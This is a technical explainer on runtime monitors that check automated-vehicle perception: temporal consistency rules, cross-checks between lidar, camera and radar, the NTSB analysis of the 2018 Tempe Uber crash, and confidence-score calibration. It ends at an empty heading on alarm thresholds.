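∀ means "for every object", ∧ means "and", ⇒ means "if the left side is true, so is the right side", and ∃ means "there is an object". P is the confidence score, and b = a means that both entries carry the same tracking identifier. *Inside* stands for four comparisons between the edges of the box and the margins of the image. These comparisons prevent false alarms about objects that enter or leave at the side.

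The rule covers only objects in the current frame, so, like the flicker rule, it detects a missing pedestrian only when she returns. To raise the alarm at once, engineers would need the reverse rule, that every confident object in the previous frame must still exist in the current one. The original rule also produces a false alarm when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van in the middle of the picture and the detector correctly gives her a score of 0.9 immediately, because she was not in the previous frame.

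A second rule requires at least 30% of an object's box to overlap with its box in the previous frame. For example, a pedestrian's box 40 pixels wide may move sideways by up to 28 pixels. If the car turns at 20 degrees per second and its camera has a focal length of 1,200 pixels, the image of a distant, stationary pedestrian shifts by about 14 pixels per frame at 30 frames per second. At 10 frames per second, the shift is 42 pixels, and the stationary pedestrian fails the check.

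Balakrishnan and colleagues ran both rules in a driving simulator, in scenes where a cyclist crosses a poorly lit road or a partly hidden pedestrian steps out. They measured computing time but did not count the errors the rules found.

| Average number of objects | Existence rule | Overlap rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.007 ms | 0.007 ms |
| 5 | 0.014 ms | 0.023 ms |
| 10 | 0.54 ms | 0.63 ms |

Half a millisecond is a small part of the 33 milliseconds between frames at 30 frames per second. But doubling the number of objects from five to ten made the existence rule almost 40 times slower. Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute this to the "there is" parts of a rule, because computing time rises exponentially with the number of objects named in them. They did not test busier scenes, and a crowded crossing can contain 50 road users.

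TQTL cannot express some useful rules, such as that an object must not "teleport" between frames or that every three-dimensional box must contain at least one lidar point. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) adds such spatial relations in Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic. The paper also discusses a simpler rule that TQTL can express: the system must give each new object a class within one second and keep that class until the object disappears. A sequence from KITTI breaks this rule because an object was classified as a cyclist in the first two frames and a pedestrian in the third. Where the rule is too strict, the paper suggests requiring the right class in four out of five frames.

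Hekmatnejad and colleagues' software works on recordings, which makes it suitable for finding faulty labels in datasets, and they found some in public driving data. If a vehicle checks while driving that an object keeps the same class until it disappears, it can report the first change of class immediately, but it can't confirm that the rule held until the object has disappeared. PerceMon accepts rules about future frames only if they specify the number of frames, and it delays its result until those frames arrive.

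All these logics require a list of named objects, which a network trained to plan a path directly from images may not produce. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead applies temporal operators to embeddings, the lists of numbers a network learns to use to describe its observations. The monitor's output closely matched what actually happened in robot manipulation tasks. This result may not carry over to driving, where scenes contain far more independently moving objects.

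### Past, present and near future

The rules above compare the current frame with earlier ones. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) combines this comparison with a check on the current value and a forecast. Kaakai and Raffi argue that a single wrong output should not cause an accident in a well-designed system, because other parts can compensate for it. An error that persists is more dangerous because a second failure is more likely to occur while it lasts.

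They illustrate the design with a model whose output should stay within a band around a straight line. Present-time monitoring raises an alarm when the output leaves the band. Near-past monitoring examines a window of recent values and can detect when the output starts to oscillate, even if every value stays inside the band. Near-future monitoring extends the current trend and raises an alarm if the output is about to leave the band.

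In driving, a monitor could apply the forecast to lane width. Suppose a network reports widths of 3.5, 3.2 and 2.9 metres in three successive frames, and the lower limit is 2.5 metres. If the trend continues, the width will be 2.6 metres in the next frame and 2.3 in the one after, which is below the limit, so the monitor can raise an alarm two frames early. The alarm would be false if the lane really narrowed and then stayed at 2.7 metres.

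Kaakai and Raffi tested only the present-time part, using Renault factory images of welds instead of driving data. Their rules for brightness and blur caught between 90% and 100% of the seriously degraded images, and between 68% and 79% of the alarms were correct. They were still developing the past and future parts, so the case for combining the three is based on reasoning, without measurements to support it.

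### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo with an automated driving system that Uber was developing, and an operator behind the wheel supervised it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the system's outputs, and the timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

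| Seconds before impact | Class given to the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
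| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at about 71 km/h. The software never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross.

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a lane, for instance, normally had the goal of following that lane. Whenever the software reclassified the woman, it stopped using her earlier positions, even though she was walking steadily across the road. An object classed as "other" had no goal either, so the software treated it as stationary.

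Classifying her consistently would not necessarily have been enough, because the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane whenever it briefly kept the class "vehicle" or "bicycle". It had no goal for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, but it could have predicted a crossing from her speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her to the right. At 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have required braking at more than 7 metres per second squared, which Uber had defined as an emergency. In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it verified the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay for fear that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The system did not warn the operator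 when the delay began.

When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. It was designed not to brake at maximum force when doing so could only make a collision less severe, not prevent it. The car hit the woman at about 63 km/h.

The one-second suppression of braking did harm, but the late recognition probably did more. Uber also capped the rate at which deceleration could increase at 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact.

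The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked down from about six seconds to one second before impact. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, partly because Volvo's radars and Uber's interfered with each other. In a Volvo simulation that assumed ideal sensors, this braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

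A class rule would have raised an alarm early. Under the rule of Hekmatnejad and colleagues, the one-second deadline expired 4.6 seconds before impact, when the lidar's class was still "other". If "other" counts as a class, the first forbidden change came 4.2 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB, the car could still have stopped in time if full braking had begun about two seconds before impact, so either alarm would have left more than two seconds to start braking.

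This assumes that the monitor tracked her as the same object throughout. The NTSB found that Uber's system treated her as a new object after each reclassification. A rule that relied on the system's own record might therefore have detected no change of class, only a series of new objects. The monitor needs its own tracks, matched by position regardless of class. We do not know how often such a rule would have raised alarms on uneventful trips, and frequent false alarms were the reason for Uber's delay.

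After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes and to allow for pedestrians who cross anywhere. It also removed the suppression, permitted braking to reduce the severity of a collision and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. Uber reported that, in its own simulation using the recorded sensor data, the new software classified the woman correctly 88 metres away and began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Because the software contained several changes, the improvement cannot be credited to the preserved history alone.

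### Errors that stay the same

The class rule worked in this example because the system kept changing its output. If it had classified the woman as a vehicle throughout, the rule would not have flagged an error, and the software would still have predicted a path along the lane. The main weakness of consistency checks is that they all miss errors that stay constant over time. If a network always places a van 2 metres too near, the van's estimated speed is still correct, and the innovation test shows no unusual gap.

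An error that grows with distance is only slightly easier to detect. Suppose a network reports every distance 10% too long while the car drives at 50 km/h. A stop sign then seems to approach at 15.3 metres per second instead of 13.9, as if the sign itself were moving towards the car at 1.4 metres per second. Signs don't move, so a monitor that compares the approach speed with the car's own speed can raise an alarm. A pedestrian ahead would show the same false movement, but 1.4 metres per second is a normal walking speed, so this check would not reveal the error.

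Tracking can reinforce an error that persists across frames. An advertising board repeatedly mistaken for a stop sign produces a track as smooth as a real sign's. Many trackers assign an object higher confidence the longer they follow it, although nearly identical images processed by the same network provide little independent confirmation. A pedestrian the detector misses in every frame never gets a track, so these checks have nothing to compare.

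## Comparison with a second sensor, model or map

A monitor needs a reference to detect an error that stays the same in every frame, such as a van always placed 2 metres too near. The reference can be a lidar's object list, another network's output or a stored map. Two sources rarely describe exactly the same moment and area, so comparing them takes several steps. The monitor also needs a rule for which source to trust when they disagree.

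### Comparing two object lists

The monitor first pairs lists produced at about the same time. If a camera network and a lidar network each deliver ten lists per second, the closest pair can still be 50 milliseconds apart. Two cars approaching each other at 50 km/h each get 1.4 metres closer in that time, so the monitor has to move each object along its estimated path before it compares positions. It also has to convert both lists to the same coordinate system, measured, for example, from the middle of the rear axle. If the camera has turned by one degree since its calibration, an object 80 metres away appears 1.4 metres too far to one side.

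Next, the monitor discards objects that only one of the sensors could have detected. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) compared only objects that were in both sensors' fields of view and within 5 metres of a drivable lane.

The monitor then has to match the entries that describe the same object. Antonante and colleagues chose the set of pairs with the smallest total distance. Suppose the lidar reports pedestrians 20 and 23 metres ahead, and the camera network reports them at 22.6 and 25.6 metres. Matching the closest pair first would put 23 with 22.6 and leave 20 with 25.6, for a total distance of 6 metres. Matching 20 with 22.6 and 23 with 25.6 gives the smallest total, 5.2 metres, and suggests that the camera network places both pedestrians 2.6 metres farther away than the lidar does.

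Antonante and colleagues ran three tests on the result. Their monitor raises an alarm if the lists contain different numbers of objects, if a matched pair is at least 2.5 metres apart, or if the two entries in a pair have different classes. A camera network that misses a pedestrian and reports a ghost elsewhere passes the first test, but the second catches the error if the ghost is far enough from the pedestrian. The van that is always reported 2 metres too near passes all three tests.

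### The function monitor of the dependability cage

The dependability cage, a monitoring design from Clausthal University of Technology in Germany, has a function monitor that compares object lists from a camera network and a lidar network. In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) based the monitor on the requirement that at least two different sources of sensor data must consistently detect every object in a region around the vehicle. The region extends in the direction of travel, and its size depends on speed and steering angle, among other things.

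Within this region, the monitor compares the class, distance, width and height of the objects in the two lists. Two entries match if every difference is below a threshold, which engineers derive from a hazard analysis. Because the two sensors deliver data at different rates, the monitor reports an inconsistency only if an object still has no match when a time limit expires.

Aslam and colleagues tested the monitor on a stationary model car, one eighth of full size. It carried a stereo camera and a small lidar camera, which records distances as well as an image. They set up three scenes:

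| Scene | Lidar camera | Stereo camera | Monitor's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden human figure outside the region | Detected | Not detected | Consistent |
| Wooden human figure inside the region | Detected | Not detected | Inconsistent |
| Traffic light inside the region | Detected | Detected | Consistent |

All three tests gave the intended result, but three static scenes are too few to estimate error rates. Both channels used the same type of detector, YOLO Nano, and apparently both took their distances from the lidar camera. An error in that sensor would then affect both lists equally, and the comparison would not reveal it. The monitor also treats two empty lists as consistent, so it raises no alarm if both networks miss a pedestrian.

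In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) moved the monitor to a full-size car, a Volkswagen ID.3. In a car park, they placed a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera network classified the picture as a truck, while the lidar network did not classify the box as any type of vehicle. When the box entered the region, the monitor raised an alarm and the car made an emergency stop.

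The lidar network was right that there was no truck, but the box was a real obstacle, so stopping was reasonable. The monitor did not need to identify which network was right, because stopping in a car park is safe either way. On a motorway, an emergency stop for every disagreement would be dangerous.

This test covered only part of the full design, which uses several networks and requires a majority of them to confirm an object in the region before the software passes it on. With only two networks, a disagreement leaves no majority. The design also has a non-AI fallback that groups lidar points and classifies the groups by shape and size, but Aslam and colleagues had not yet validated the switch to it. Like the model-car tests, the 2026 evaluation was qualitative and produced no error rates.

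### Finding the faulty source

If the lidar detects a pedestrian and the camera network doesn't, either the camera network has missed a real pedestrian or the lidar has made a false detection. The two outputs alone aren't enough to tell which. A third source, such as radar, can identify the error, provided that at most one of the three is wrong.

However, majority voting can remove a real object that only one sensor detects. At night, for example, the lidar may be the only sensor to detect a pedestrian in dark clothing. Suppose three independent sources each miss 1% of pedestrians. A majority vote then misses about 0.03%, while a car that reacts to any single report misses only 0.0001%. But that car also reacts to false detections from all three sources, roughly three times as many as from one.

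How many faults can a set of comparisons identify? Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, adapted a theory about computers whose processors test one another. In the 2022 version, a system is κ-diagnosable if the pattern of passed and failed tests always identifies every fault, as long as there are no more than κ faults. When each test compares two items, and N is the number of possible faults, three conditions together guarantee this:

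- κ is at most (N − 1) / 2.
- Each item takes part in at least κ tests.
- The tests link every sufficiently large group of items to enough items outside the group.

If each source can fail in only one way, N is the number of sources. With two sources, the limit is 0.5, so the monitor cannot identify even one fault. With three, it can identify one fault, and with five, it can identify two.

Two comparisons are enough to identify the faulty source among three, provided that at most one is faulty. Suppose the monitor compares the camera with the lidar and the lidar with the radar. If only the first comparison fails, the camera is wrong. If only the second fails, the radar is wrong. If both fail, the lidar is wrong. Antonante and colleagues show that if more than one source can be faulty, five different combinations of faults can explain two failed comparisons.

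Engineers cannot use the comparisons to confirm that the number of faults is within the limit, so they have to justify this assumption another way. For example, if low sun makes two cameras miss the same pedestrian, they outvote a correct lidar, and the monitor identifies the lidar as faulty.

Antonante and colleagues ran Baidu's open-source driving software, Apollo, in a driving simulator to test several ways of finding the fault. They compared the outputs of the camera, lidar, radar and sensor fusion in every pair. The ten scenarios included an overturned truck and a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked truck. The table gives each method's accuracy at finding faults in outputs (such as the camera's object list) and in the modules that produce them.

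| Method | Outputs | Modules |
|---|---|---|
| Blame both sources in a failed test | 89.1% | 72.1% |
| Blame the source ranked less reliable | 94.7% | 85.6% |
| Find the smallest set of faults that explains the tests | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| Use a probabilistic model trained on known faults | 96.7% | 83.0% |

The trained model was best at identifying faulty outputs, but a fixed ranking of the sources was nearly as good and was better at identifying faulty modules. Antonante and colleagues ranked radar first, followed by sensor fusion, lidar and camera. A ranking is easy to build and explain, but it identifies the wrong source as faulty whenever the more trusted source in a pair fails. Adding comparisons between successive moments improved the trained model's accuracy for outputs by only 0.2 percentage points.

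These results come from 165 simulated test samples, apparently drawn from the same scenarios as the training samples, so accuracy on real roads may well be lower. The four outputs are also not fully independent, because sensor fusion builds its object list from the other three.

### A simpler checker for missed obstacles

To prevent collisions with objects that a network has missed, a monitor can act on every obstacle that a second source reports in the car's path, without determining which source is wrong. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) does this with a plain geometric algorithm on lidar data. If the algorithm finds an obstacle that the network's object list does not cover, and the car could hit that obstacle before stopping, the car brakes. The algorithm does not need to classify the obstacle, because the car must avoid it whatever it is.

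Bansal and colleagues chose to study missed obstacles because of their role in real crashes. They list four fatal crashes with public investigation reports, including the Tempe crash. In the other three, the system did not detect a truck or a crash barrier in the vehicle's path.

The Depth Clustering algorithm works with a lidar whose laser beams are stacked vertically. Starting with the lowest beam, which normally hits the road, it calculates the slope of the line from each measured point to the next one up. On a flat road the slope is close to zero. If two neighbouring beams hit the vertical back of a car, the slope between those points is 90 degrees. The slope therefore rises from 0 to 90 degrees in at most two steps, so at least one step is 45 degrees or more. The algorithm reports an obstacle when the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, so it must detect the car. Bansal and colleagues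 note that nobody had been able to produce this kind of proof for a perception system based on deep learning.

Lidar beams spread out with distance, so a low obstacle far away can fall between them. A 64-beam lidar mounted 2.2 metres above the ground was certain to detect obstacles at least 0.5 metres tall anywhere within its 75-metre range, provided they were wide enough. At 75 metres, the obstacle had to be at least 17 centimetres wide.

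*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), an earlier paper by the same team, gives further conditions. At least one beam must hit the road in front of the obstacle, which excludes anything closer than 6.7 metres to the main lidar. The beams must also return to the sensor, which may not happen in fog, rain or dust, or if a surface is extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the method to air taxis with a simpler, more cautious rule that an obstacle must be large enough for two consecutive lidar points to land on it.

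Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public driving data, with 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison with the labels found 163 possible misses, which the team checked by hand. In 153 cases, the label was larger than the obstacle or in the wrong place. In the other ten, the algorithm had split one vehicle into several boxes, so it had missed no obstacles. If the 7,565 cases were independent, this would mean a miss rate below about 0.04% with 95% confidence. But the same vehicles appear in many successive frames, so the evidence is weaker than that.

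The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. The full algorithm also filters out noise and groups the remaining points, and in principle these later steps could remove a real obstacle.

The distance at which detection is certain also limits how fast the car can safely drive:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here, a is the deceleration, L is the delay before braking and D is the distance available for stopping. Bansal and colleagues simulated a 32-beam lidar and an obstacle 0.75 metres tall, with a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.01 seconds. This gave a maximum speed of 17.7 metres per second, or 64 km/h, with a stopping distance of about 21 metres. A more realistic delay of half a second would reduce the maximum speed to about 52 km/h. With the same half-second delay on a wet road, where the car could brake at only 4 metres per second squared,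 it would be about 40 km/h.

In the simulation, Bansal and colleagues hid a vehicle ahead from the driving software. Below 64 km/h, the outcomes were the same as when the car braked fully from the start, but above that speed there were more collisions. The guarantee applies to obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a pedestrian who walks into the car's path.

Bansal and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that lidar range falls to a tenth in haze and a hundredth in dense fog. A range of 75 metres would shrink to 7.5 metres in haze and 75 centimetres in dense fog. This is probably too pessimistic, because the rule accounts only for light that the air absorbs or scatters, whereas the main limit on range in clear air is that reflected light spreads out and weakens with distance. For a safety limit, though, underestimating the range is safer than overestimating it.

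This design always acts on the more alarming report, so it does not need to decide which source is right. However, it causes unnecessary braking whenever the lidar algorithm produces a ghost obstacle in the car's path. Brief ghost obstacles had little effect on speed in the simulation, but the test on real recordings measured only missed obstacles.

### Comparison with a map or another network

A stored map can reveal errors that repeat in every frame. If a network keeps mistaking an advertising board for a stop sign, the map will show no stop sign at that spot. The opposite conflict is harder to interpret. If the map shows a stop sign 60 metres ahead and the detector reports none, the detector may have missed it, a lorry may be hiding it, or someone may have removed it since the survey. Antonante and colleagues mention an algorithm by Lambert and Hays that detects such changes in high-definition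 maps.

The monitor also needs the car's exact position. If the estimated position is wrong by 5 metres, every sign on the map appears 5 metres from its true place, and a correct detection looks like an error. A map contains no pedestrians or vehicles, so the monitor can't use it to tell when the network has missed one. At most, the map can show that a reported position is impossible, such as a car inside a building.

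A second network that processes the same camera image needs no additional sensor and can reveal mistakes that only one network makes. Developers also use groups of networks to estimate uncertainty. But neither network can detect a pedestrian hidden by glare in the image. Bansal and colleagues point out that running several copies of a system offers no protection against faults in the algorithm or its implementation, because every copy has them. Two different networks share fewer faults, but if their training data contains no wheelchair users, both may fail to recognise one.

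### Errors with a shared cause

If two channels each miss 1% of objects and their misses are independent, both miss the same object in 0.01% of cases, or 1 in 10,000. If instead a tenth of each channel's misses have a shared cause that makes both channels miss the same object, these shared misses alone make up 0.1% of all objects. The other misses, 0.9% of objects for each channel, coincide by chance in about 0.9% × 0.9% = 0.008% of cases. In total, both channels miss the same object in about 0.11% of cases, or 11 in 10,000.

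Improving each network separately hardly lowers the joint miss rate here. Halving the independent misses of both channels reduces it only from 0.108% to 0.102%, and adding a third channel with the same weakness still leaves it at 0.1%. Even if only 1% of the misses share a cause, the joint rate is twice what it would be with independent channels.

Joint misses also become more common if some objects are difficult for both channels, even if no single cause affects both channels at the same time. Suppose each channel misses 5.5% of the most difficult tenth of objects and 0.5% of the rest. Each still misses 1% overall. If the misses are independent within each group, the channels jointly miss about 0.03% of all objects, about three times the original estimate. Among the difficult objects, the joint rate is about 0.3%.

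Different sensors share some causes of error but not others. Glare affects cameras much more than radar. Fog interferes with cameras and lidar because both depend on light, while radar waves pass through it more easily. Even very different sensors can miss the same rare objects if developers train their networks on recordings of the same journeys. The geometric lidar algorithm avoids this problem because it does not learn from examples.

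Developers can measure how much the misses overlap by counting joint misses in labelled recordings. If they expect one joint miss in 10,000 objects and find 11, the expected figure is clearly wrong. They need separate counts for fog, glare, darkness and rare objects, because an average over all journeys can hide a strong overlap in one condition. The count can also be too low if people use lidar data to label the objects, because they may overlook an object that the lidar did not register, and the joint miss will then go uncounted.

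The experiments above do not provide such rates, because the tests of the function monitor contain too few scenes and Bansal and colleagues created the network's misses artificially. Multiplying two channels' separate miss rates is safe only if someone has measured how often both miss together.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Developers disagree about whether additional types of sensor are worth having. Waymo's automated vehicles combine cameras, lidar and radar. Tesla relies on cameras and began removing radar from new cars in 2021.

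The main argument for using several types of sensor is that they fail for different reasons. Lidar and radar measure distance directly and work in the dark, while a single camera has to infer distance from the image. Aslam and colleagues (2024) describe a 2016 crash in which a Tesla hit a lorry with white sides under a bright sky, after neither the driver nor the driving software recognised it. Lidar does not depend on the contrast between a lorry and the sky. However, that Tesla had a forward-facing radar, so a second sensor is useful only if the software acts on its measurements.

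Developers of camera-only systems argue that people drive mainly by sight, so camera images should contain enough information. Cameras are cheap, which makes it easier to equip a large fleet and collect varied training data. Each additional type of sensor needs calibration and maintenance and introduces new errors. For example, a radar may register a metal bridge above the road as an obstacle, and the software then has to decide whether to ignore it. On this view, developers should focus on making one kind of perception very good.

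The points about cost and false alarms are persuasive. The argument from human sight is weaker, because it shows that images usually contain enough information but not that a particular network extracts it. Removing a sensor also does not solve the problem of conflicting outputs. If the camera and the radar disagree, at least one is wrong. Without the radar, a camera error remains but no longer causes a conflict.

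A camera-only car can still compare the outputs of overlapping cameras or different networks. These comparisons can reveal a dirty lens or a mistake by one network, but darkness, fog or low sun can affect all the cameras at once. The car therefore has to detect poor visibility from the images themselves and slow down before it misses objects.

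## Confidence scores and low-confidence alarms

A monitor without a second sensor or a map can still read the confidence score the network attaches to each output and raise an alarm when the score is low. This check takes almost no computing time. How well it works depends on how the network computes the score and on what a score of, say, 0.9 means.

### Where a score comes from

The last layer of a network that sorts objects into classes produces a raw number for each class, called a logit, which can be positive or negative. The softmax function converts the logits into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

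score of a class = e^(its logit) / sum of e^(logit) over all classes

With two classes, the scores depend only on the gap between the logits. If "pedestrian" has a logit 4 higher than "cyclist", its score is 1 / (1 + e^−4) = 0.98. Many detectors instead apply the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−logit), to each class separately, so the scores don't have to add up to 1.

Neither formula accounts for how often the network has been right. Training typically penalises the network by −ln(score of the right class), so raising a correct score from 0.90 to 0.99 still cuts the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010. A network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can keep lowering the penalty by making its logits larger. On new images it is right less often, but the logits are just as large, so the scores are too high. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes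 such overconfidence as a known problem of neural detectors.

A network can also give a high confidence score to an object outside its training classes. Ferreira and colleagues mention a dog that crosses the road in front of a network whose classes don't include dogs. Softmax still divides a total of 1 among the classes the network has, and one of them may get most of it.

### Calibration error

If scores are well calibrated, about 30 out of 100 predictions with a score of 0.3 should be correct, to take the example given in *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021). The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Engineers sort labelled outputs into bins by score and calculate:

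calibration error = sum over all bins of (outputs in the bin / all outputs) × |share correct − mean score|

Here is an illustrative example with 1,000 outputs:

| Scores in the bin | Outputs | Mean score | Share correct | Gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 500 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
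| 0.8 to 1.0 | 200 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.030 |

The calibration error is 0.06. Outputs scored above 0.8, which the car is most likely to act on, are off by 0.15, but the many low-scoring outputs lower the total. Two other measures avoid this. The average calibration error, 0.08 here, gives every bin the same weight, and the maximum calibration error is the largest gap, 0.15. All three can hide a group of road users whose scores are consistently too high.

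A well-calibrated confidence score can still be useless for finding errors. If a detector gave every box a score of 0.6 and 60% of its boxes were correct, its calibration error would be zero, but no threshold could separate the correct boxes from the wrong ones.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number, the temperature. At a temperature of 2, the gap of 4 shrinks to 2 and the score falls from 0.98 to 0.88. Engineers choose the temperature that best fits a set of labelled recordings they did not use for training. The class with the highest logit stays the same, so the correction does not change how the object is classified.

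A single temperature can't correct scores that are too high for cars and too low for cyclists. Engineers can fit a separate temperature for each class or use a more flexible correction. Platt scaling multiplies the logits and shifts them. Isotonic regression fits a never-decreasing step function that converts each score to the observed share of correct outputs.

These corrections take little computation, and they often outperform methods that build calibration into training. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) cites a comparison by Kuzucu and colleagues in which isotonic regression beat one such method, *Cal-DETR* (2023), by more than 7 percentage points of calibration error on COCO.

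However, temperature scaling of sigmoid scores never changes their order. A ghost object that scored higher than a real pedestrian before the correction still scores higher afterwards. The corrected scores match actual accuracy more closely, but a monitor that flags the lowest-scoring tenth of outputs will flag the same ones as before.

### What a score has to cover in object detection

A classifier's output is either right or wrong, but the meaning of an object detector's confidence score also depends on how far a box can be misplaced and still count as correct. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a location-aware calibration error that is low when a detector gives each box a score equal to its overlap with the true box.

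Calibration error can be much larger when it accounts for position errors. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested a camera-based detector on nuScenes, using a location-aware measure in which a position error of 1 metre halves the credit for a correct detection. After isotonic regression for each class, the ordinary calibration error was 3.0%, but the location-aware error was 22.9%. For a lidar detector, the figures were 1.9% and 9.1%. A planner that treats a score of 0.9 as confirmation of a pedestrian's exact position would therefore rely far too much on the camera.

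Detectors also often produce several boxes for one object. Most detectors use non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others that overlap it heavily. Any duplicate that survives counts as a ghost object. *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* (2023) proposes a calibration that accounts for the overlap between boxes, as a possible replacement for the deletion. Such post-processing can change calibration considerably. In Faster R-CNN, according to *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022), it turned object scores that were too low into scores that were too high. Engineers should therefore measure calibration on the list of detections that the vehicle uses.

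*Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) notes that precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct, may also vary between image regions, so the same score can mean different things in different parts of an image. It therefore adjusts the scores by position.

Detectors also discard low-scoring candidates, which can hide poor calibration. Suppose a detector produces 100 boxes with a score of 0.9, of which 90 are real, and 100 boxes with a score of 0.3, of which 60 are real. A threshold of 0.5 removes the second group, which should have scored 0.6. The remaining boxes look perfectly calibrated, although 60 real objects are missing. *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) calls calibration of the returned boxes alone "local" and treats it as a weaker, incomplete form.

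Researchers disagree about whether to include low-scoring boxes when measuring calibration. If a detector keeps hundreds of boxes per image, most of the low-scoring ones are noise, which can dominate the result. But discarding them can penalise a reasonable detector that simply gives low scores. For a vehicle, it is probably sensible to measure calibration both with and without them, because the planner uses the filtered list and a monitor can use the full one.

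### Calibration in bad weather and new places

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime images and tested them in four other conditions. They counted a box as correct if its class was right and it overlapped the true box by more than 0.5. The table gives the calibration error of three of the detectors, and the relative fall in mean average precision from clear weather to night.

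| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Fall in precision at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.284 | 0.237 | 0.256 | 50% |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.579 | 63% |

YOLO11m's calibration error was lowest at night, when the detector performed worst. It found 36% of the people in the night images, compared with 55% in clear weather. Mahin and colleagues conclude that the YOLO detectors' scores are more reliable, which is true of the boxes the detectors report. But calibration error doesn't count missed objects, so it can be low even when a detector misses most of the people in the images.

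The very low calibration errors may also be partly due to low-scoring candidate boxes. If 95% of the boxes have scores near 0.01 and almost all are wrong, those boxes are nearly perfectly calibrated. A gap of 0.3 between confidence and accuracy in the other 5% would then add only 0.015 to the total error. DETR's mean average precision was only 28% even in clear weather, less than half of YOLO11m's, so its results may reflect this particular training run more than the design.

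Beemelmanns and colleagues studied how changing conditions affect a correction. They fitted each correction on ordinary nuScenes data, then tested it on other ordinary data and on artificially corrupted data, with ten types of corruption at three strengths. The table shows calibration errors in percent.

| Correction | Camera, ordinary | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, ordinary | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
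| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| One temperature | 7.9 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 15.8 |
| One temperature per class | 5.3 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 13.4 |
| Isotonic regression per class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |

Isotonic regression for each class remained the best of these corrections, but its error on corrupted data more than doubled for the camera and nearly quadrupled for the lidar. Beemelmanns and colleagues say that corrections fitted on ordinary data give errors close to the uncorrected detector's when the data is corrupted. This is accurate for the single temperature on the camera detector, but it understates the benefit of the corrections fitted for each class.

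Their own method also measures how familiar the network's internal description of an object is, and adjusts the score accordingly. This reduced isotonic regression's error on corrupted camera data only slightly, from 7.4% to 7.2%. It helped more when they trained and calibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where the error fell from 5.1% to 3.6%. The adjustment takes about 9 milliseconds on a data-centre processor. A simpler version takes 0.6 milliseconds but loses almost all the gain on corrupted camera data.

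### Choosing the alarm threshold

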